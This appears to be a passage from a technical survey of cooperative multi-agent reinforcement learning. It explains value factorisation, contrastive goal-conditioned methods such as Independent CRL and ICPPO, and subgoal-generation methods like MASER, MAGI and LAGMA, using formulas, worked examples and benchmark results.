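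In a simulation of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan, MA-USFA also did better than both simple rules, especially when different junctions had different priorities. Unlike VDN, MA-USFA needs information from several agents when choosing actions. In the traffic test, each signal used information from its neighbours.

New teammates cause a similar problem even if the task stays the same, because their behaviour changes what each stored policy will achieve. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, 2025) addresses this by evaluating stored policies with difference rewards, which measure the agent's own contribution. The method worked with new teams in simulated foraging, predator-prey and cooking tasks, and the paper also demonstrates it on physical robots.

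### Changing how the utilities combine

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to remove the restriction that makes coordination hard to learn. Its method splits the team's value in several rounds, and each round has to improve on the joint action from the one before. The method outperformed earlier value-decomposition methods in one-step games that QMIX can't represent, and in predator-prey and StarCraft tests. It doesn't need a list of reward features, so it may suit tasks where nobody knows how to make an easier version.

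Dropping the restriction can also help when agents learn only from stored data. *B3C* (2025) found that a critic with unrestricted mixing usually did better than one with a sum or a monotonic function, although the sum sometimes did as well on easy data. The paper suggests that a restricted critic has particular trouble with joint actions missing from the data.

The restriction also matters in practical tasks such as maintenance. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a system with two redundant components, where each agent decides whether to repair its own. If one working component is enough, an agent should repair its component only when the other agent does not, to avoid the expense of a second repair. The agents therefore need to choose different actions, and neither a sum nor a monotonic function can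 fully represent that dependence.

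## One goal for the whole team

Using UneVEn requires listing the events that gain or lose the team points. It is simpler to specify only the outcome the team should bring about, such as "all enemies are defeated", and give no other reward. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams this way in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, on tasks where random actions almost never succeed.

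### Describing the outcome

A battle is won wherever the survivors are standing, so Nimonkar and colleagues use a map m that reduces the observations of all N agents to the part that matters:

g_t = m(o₁, …, o_N)

Here g_t is the *achieved goal*, which describes what the team has brought about at time t. The *commanded goal* g is what the user wants. In the combat tasks, m adds up the health of all the enemies, and the commanded goal is 0. Against three enemies with 40 points of health each, the achieved goal starts at 120, and the team wins when it falls to 0.

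The team receives a reward of 1 at each step when the achieved goal equals the commanded one, and 0 otherwise. The agents therefore maximise the discounted sum of the probabilities of being at the goal at each step, as a single contrastive agent does. For goals that an agent never hits precisely, such as exact positions, a probability density replaces each probability.

This objective doesn't penalise failed attempts, which makes some coordination problems easier. Suppose the two hunters from the previous section have only the goal "the prey is caught", and both act at random. Without discounting, a hunter who tries to catch succeeds with probability 1/3, the chance that the partner tries too. A hunter who moves may still succeed later, but only with probability 0.13, so the hunters would learn to hunt. But if lone attempts cause injuries, this goal gives the hunters no reason to avoid such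 attempts except that they end the hunt.

The choice of map seems to matter little. In one test, Nimonkar and colleagues left out the map and gave the agents a complete observation as their goal, in which every enemy had zero health and the other details came from an arbitrary recorded moment. Despite the irrelevant details, the agents did even better than with the sum, possibly because the full observation contains useful context that the sum leaves out.

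### A shared critic with a local view

The method of Nimonkar and colleagues is called *Independent CRL*, where CRL stands for contrastive reinforcement learning. All the agents share one policy and one critic:

- the policy π(aᵢ | oᵢ, g) chooses an action from the agent's own observation and the commanded goal
- the critic f(oᵢ, aᵢ, g) = −‖φ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − ψ(g)‖ scores how likely the action is to lead to the goal

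Neither network receives the other agents' observations or actions. The observation can include the agent's number or type, so that agents sharing a policy can do different jobs.

The critic learns to tell real futures from random ones, as in the single-agent version. The original algorithm works like this:

1. The agents pursue the commanded goal for an episode, and the program stores what each of them saw and did.
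2. The program picks an agent at random, along with one of its observations and the action it took.
3. It applies m to what the same agent saw a random number of steps later. The result is the positive example.
4. It uses the achieved goals from the other examples in the batch, which come from all the agents, as negative examples.
5. The critic learns to score the positive example above the negative ones, and the policy learns to choose actions that score highly for goals the agents did achieve.

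The agents can therefore still learn from a lost battle. If the enemies' total health fell from 120 to 70, the agents learn which actions reduce it to 70, even though the commanded goal was 0.

Because the program pools every agent's examples, the critic learns an average over the agents. Suppose two agents get the same observation and take the same action, which leads to the goal 60% of the time for one agent and 20% for the other. If both cases are equally common, the critic learns 40% for both. Adding the agent's number to its observation lets the critic learn a separate value for each agent, but the critic still averages over everything the agent can't see, including what its teammates are doing at that moment.

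This can hide the value of coordination. Suppose two agents each press one of two buttons, and the team succeeds if they choose the same one. While the partner presses at random, each button leads to success half the time, so the critic values both equally. It can learn which button is better only once the partner happens to favour one. Nimonkar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training each agent on its own view maximises a lower bound on the objective of a critic that sees everything. In the button example, this bound is zero, so it gives the agents no guidance. The proof also assumes that the training goals come from all the agents' observations, while step 3 uses only one agent's view.

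One agent's view may not show what the team has achieved. In the combat tasks, the program counts any enemy the agent can't see as having full health, which is 40 points in this example. If an agent sees one enemy with 10 points left, and its teammates have reduced two others to 20 points each outside its view, the true total is 50, but the program records 10 + 40 + 40 = 90 for that agent. If the agent had helped its teammates by luring an enemy away from them, its record would show little of the benefit. A revised version of the paper takes the achieved goals from all the agents' observations. It also reports that using local goals doesn't significantly reduce performance, so the problem seems to have been small in these tasks.

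### Results with a reward only for success

The main baselines, IPPO and MAPPO, both build on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which learns from fresh experience and limits how far each update can change the policy. If A is the advantage of an action and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage and a probability of 50% gains nothing further once its probability reaches 60%. IPPO (independent PPO) applies this to each agent separately, usually with shared networks. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) also gives the value function the state of the whole environment during training.

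Nimonkar and colleagues gave both baselines a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Until the first win, every attempt earns 0, so no action appears better than any other. The table shows the highest average win rate each method reached in five battles modelled on the video game StarCraft. Marines, stalkers, zealots and hydralisks are types of unit.

| Battle | Independent CRL | IPPO | MAPPO |
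|---|---|---|---|
| **3 marines on each side** | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| **8 marines on each side** | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| **2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side** | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| **3 stalkers against 5 zealots** | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| **6 hydralisks against 8 zealots** | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Independent CRL won any battles in the last four rows. In the first row, its win rate was almost three times MAPPO's. MAPPO's result varied enormously between runs, probably because a few lucky wins in some runs gave it something to learn from. The baselines often do well with the usual rewards, which are also given for partial progress, so the table mainly shows how well each method learns when success is rare.

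The advantage was smaller on maps where the starting positions and unit types changed at random. Independent CRL learned faster than MAPPO on these maps, but with 5 units per side MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate. Independent CRL did better with 10 units. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness helped the baselines explore.

In a game of tag, the agents reach their goal often, so rare success is less of a problem. With three agents, Independent CRL scored about 4,700 and IPPO about 3,600. Nimonkar and colleagues describe the two as matched, since Independent CRL's results varied considerably. With six agents, Independent CRL scored about 16,300 and IPPO about 5,200.

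They also divided the control of a simulated ant among four agents. Each moved the two joints of one leg, and together they had to bring the ant to a target up to 10 metres away. The team trained with Independent CRL spent about 271 of 1,000 steps within half a metre of the target, compared with 7 for a team trained with IPPO. Independent CRL began to succeed after about 1 million steps, while a single contrastive agent that controlled all eight joints took 2 million. But the team's performance levelled off while the single agent continued to improve. This is probably because two joints are easier to learn to control than eight, but separate controllers can't coordinate the legs as precisely.

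### Different jobs, but the same goal

Although the agents share a policy, they seem to take on different roles. Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, learned to stay back, while zealots moved in to fight at close range. To test how much the policy relied on unit types, Nimonkar and colleagues removed this information from the agents' observations. In the battle with two stalkers and three zealots, the win rate fell from 89% to 66% when agents couldn't see their own type, and to 0% when they couldn't see their teammates' types either. The second drop is hard to interpret because every team on this map has the same composition, so teammates' types give an agent no information beyond what it could get from its own type. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the policy failed because such inputs never appeared in training.

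In the combat tasks, the commanded goal is always a total enemy health of 0. Before the first win, the network has trained only on totals above 0, so it has to extrapolate to 0, which is a limited kind of generalisation between goals. The experiments never include a different commanded goal, such as defeating all the enemies but one. They therefore test whether a team can learn from rare success, but not whether it can transfer what it has learned to a new goal.

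The ant trained on many goals, drawn at random from a disc around its starting point. The test targets came from the same disc, so the results don't show how the team would do with targets further away. The block-stacking policy of Thomas and colleagues also learned many team goals. It trained in stages, which independent CRL doesn't need, with increasingly tall towers and disordered starting positions so that success was never too rare.

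### Exploration before the first success

Until a team first wins, something other than success must guide its behaviour. Nimonkar and colleagues tracked one team as it learned the battle with stalkers and zealots. At first, the agents fled and died when they reached the edge of the map. Before their first win, at around 2 million steps, they tried fleeing in different directions and then began to stand still and shoot. By 4 million steps, they had learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy and to distract others by moving just out of range. Agents trained with IPPO still behaved more or less at random at the end of training.

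*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) had described similar behaviour in a single simulated robot arm. The arm had to move a block to another bin, given only one picture of the desired result. It learned to move its hand, push the block and grasp it before it first completed the task. Drawing on this work and their own results, Nimonkar and colleagues name two conditions for such exploration. The critic must learn separate embeddings that capture how the environment changes over time, and the agents must pursue one distant goal rather than a series of easier ones.

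Two further tests support the view that the critic's form matters. MAPPO never won the same battle, even with random noise added to its actions or network parameters, or with rewards for varied actions. Nimonkar and colleagues also compared several methods that learn from relabelled goals. After 8 million steps, Independent CRL won 82% of battles. An otherwise identical version, in which a single network received the observation, action and goal together, won 31%. Copying the actions that had led to each achieved goal won 38%, and hindsight relabelling with Q-learning won none. Relabelling alone therefore can't explain the result. The difference was less clear after 5 million steps, when Independent CRL won 33% in this comparison, about the same as copying, but 60% in another experiment on the same map.

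When Nimonkar and colleagues first published their results, they knew of no theory that explained this exploration. A month later, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed one for single agents. They assume that training makes the embedding of a state and action equal to the average embedding of the states that follow. The critic's score is then

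φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average over future states s_f of ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action therefore moves toward states whose embeddings are similar to the goal's, as if it were rewarded for that similarity.

At the start of training, all the embeddings are similar, so every state resembles the goal. A feature shared by every state doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Because the embeddings have a fixed length, training removes the shared part to make room for useful differences. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that states on unsuccessful routes lose their resemblance to the goal. In the nine-square grid, an agent that had searched only column a for c3 would then be drawn towards b1, which still resembles the goal. Once the agent reaches its goal, states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent begins to repeat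 that route.

The effect also appeared in their experiments when they stored the embeddings in a table instead of computing them with a neural network. They attribute it to the low rank of the embeddings. The analysis doesn't cover teams, however. A state may stop resembling the goal only because a teammate acted badly there, and the team might then avoid that state even though better coordination would have succeeded.

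### Letting the program choose the goals

Other methods generate intermediate goals for a team that already has a task reward. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *MASER*, choose a separate subgoal for each agent from its past observations. The program takes a stored episode and selects the moment with the highest value of

α · Qᵢ + (1 − α) · Q_total / N

where Qᵢ is the agent's own utility and Q_total the team's value, as in QMIX. With α = 0, every agent's subgoal comes from the same moment. With α = 1, each agent ignores the team's value. Jeon and colleagues used α = 0.5, which worked better than either extreme and much better than random subgoals. The agent then receives an extra reward for being close to its subgoal, with closeness measured in an embedding that places observations together if they have similar action values. In the stalker and zealot battle, the zealots' subgoals came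 from an early moment when they stood in front to protect the stalkers. The stalkers' subgoals came from a later moment when they were shooting from a distance.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reaching Consensus in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Goal Imagination*, give all the agents one common goal. Their method, MAGI, uses a generative network to propose states the team could reach within a fixed number of steps, and a goal critic to select the most valuable one. Each agent receives this goal as an input and earns a small reward for moving closer to it. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, MAGI scored −11.1, compared with −17.6 and −20.3 for two methods that planned actions with a learned model. It also beat PPO in simulated football with up to five players per side. Goals too near gave the agents little guidance, and goals too far ahead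 were hard to reach. MAGI computes the goal from the full state, so agents with a limited view would need to receive the goal from an outside source while they act.

Na and Moon (2024), in *LAGMA*, use the goal only during training. They define a goal state as the final state of an episode with the highest possible total reward. The program groups similar states, records the average return from each group, and stores the most successful routes through the groups. An agent team that moves onto such a route earns a bonus of

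γ · max( C(s′) − max over a′ of Q_total(s′, a′), 0 )

where C(s′) is the average return recorded for the new state's group. Suppose C(s′) is 0.6, the network's current estimate is 0.2, and γ = 0.9. The bonus is 0.36, which raises the bootstrapped part of the training target from 0.18 to 0.54. That is the target the network would have had if it had already estimated 0.6. The bonus disappears once the estimate catches up. LAGMA did better than QMIX and MASER in StarCraft battles with both frequent and rarer rewards.

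| Method | Who has the goal | Source of the goal | Task reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent CRL** | Whole team | The user | No |
| **MASER** | Each agent | A valuable past observation | Yes |
| **MAGI** | Whole team | A valuable imagined state | Yes |
| **LAGMA** | Whole team | Routes from successful episodes | Yes |

The last column matters most when success is rare. MASER, MAGI and LAGMA choose goals by their value, and before the first reward these values contain almost no information about the task. Nimonkar and colleagues tested this with MASER in the stalker and zealot battle. The reward that Jeon and colleagues called sparse gave 200 points for winning, but it also gave 10 for each enemy killed and deducted 5 for each ally lost. When only winning earned a reward, MASER won at most 1% of battles, while Independent CRL won 60% after 5 million steps. The comparison shows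 that MASER depends on intermediate rewards, but not which method would do better with them.

### Contrastive learning with PPO

Independent CRL learns off-policy from a replay buffer, whereas most work on cooperative teams now uses methods like PPO. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, combined the two approaches. Their critic learns contrastively, as before, and PPO uses it to calculate the advantage:

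A(o, a, g) = Q(o, a, g) − average over a′ of Q(o, a′, g)

Here Q is the negative distance between the embeddings, and the average weights each action by its probability, as in COMA. The team version, ICPPO, still uses shared networks, local observations and one fixed goal.

ICPPO did better than Independent CRL in all three groups of team tasks. On a scale where 1 is the best performance, ICPPO scored 0.956 in StarCraft-like battles and Independent CRL scored 0.840. In Connector, where each agent must draw a line to its target without blocking the others, the scores were 0.955 and 0.909. In a navigation task with continuous movements, they were 0.692 and 0.626.

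Osman and colleagues also compared ICPPO with IPPO trained on detailed, hand-designed rewards, a much harder test than the win-only reward used in 2025. ICPPO matched IPPO in the battles and did better in Connector but worse in the navigation task. When movements are continuous, the program can only estimate the average in the formula from a sample of actions, which may make the advantages less reliable.

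In Connector, the gap between ICPPO and IPPO grew with team size. Both methods succeeded about 91% of the time with three agents. With ten agents on a larger grid, ICPPO succeeded in 46.2% of attempts and IPPO in 39.3%. With 23 agents, the rates fell to 10.7% and 0.6%. Osman and colleagues suggest that IPPO suffers more on large grids because bootstrapping errors build up over longer routes and successful connections become rarer.

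Osman and colleagues also tested how much performance depends on the designer's choices, using seven reasonable reward functions for IPPO and seven goal descriptions for ICPPO. In both tasks, performance varied far more between the rewards than between the goals, and even coarse goals worked fairly well. ICPPO's critic still has no information about what the other agents are doing, and they leave a version with a centralised critic to future work.
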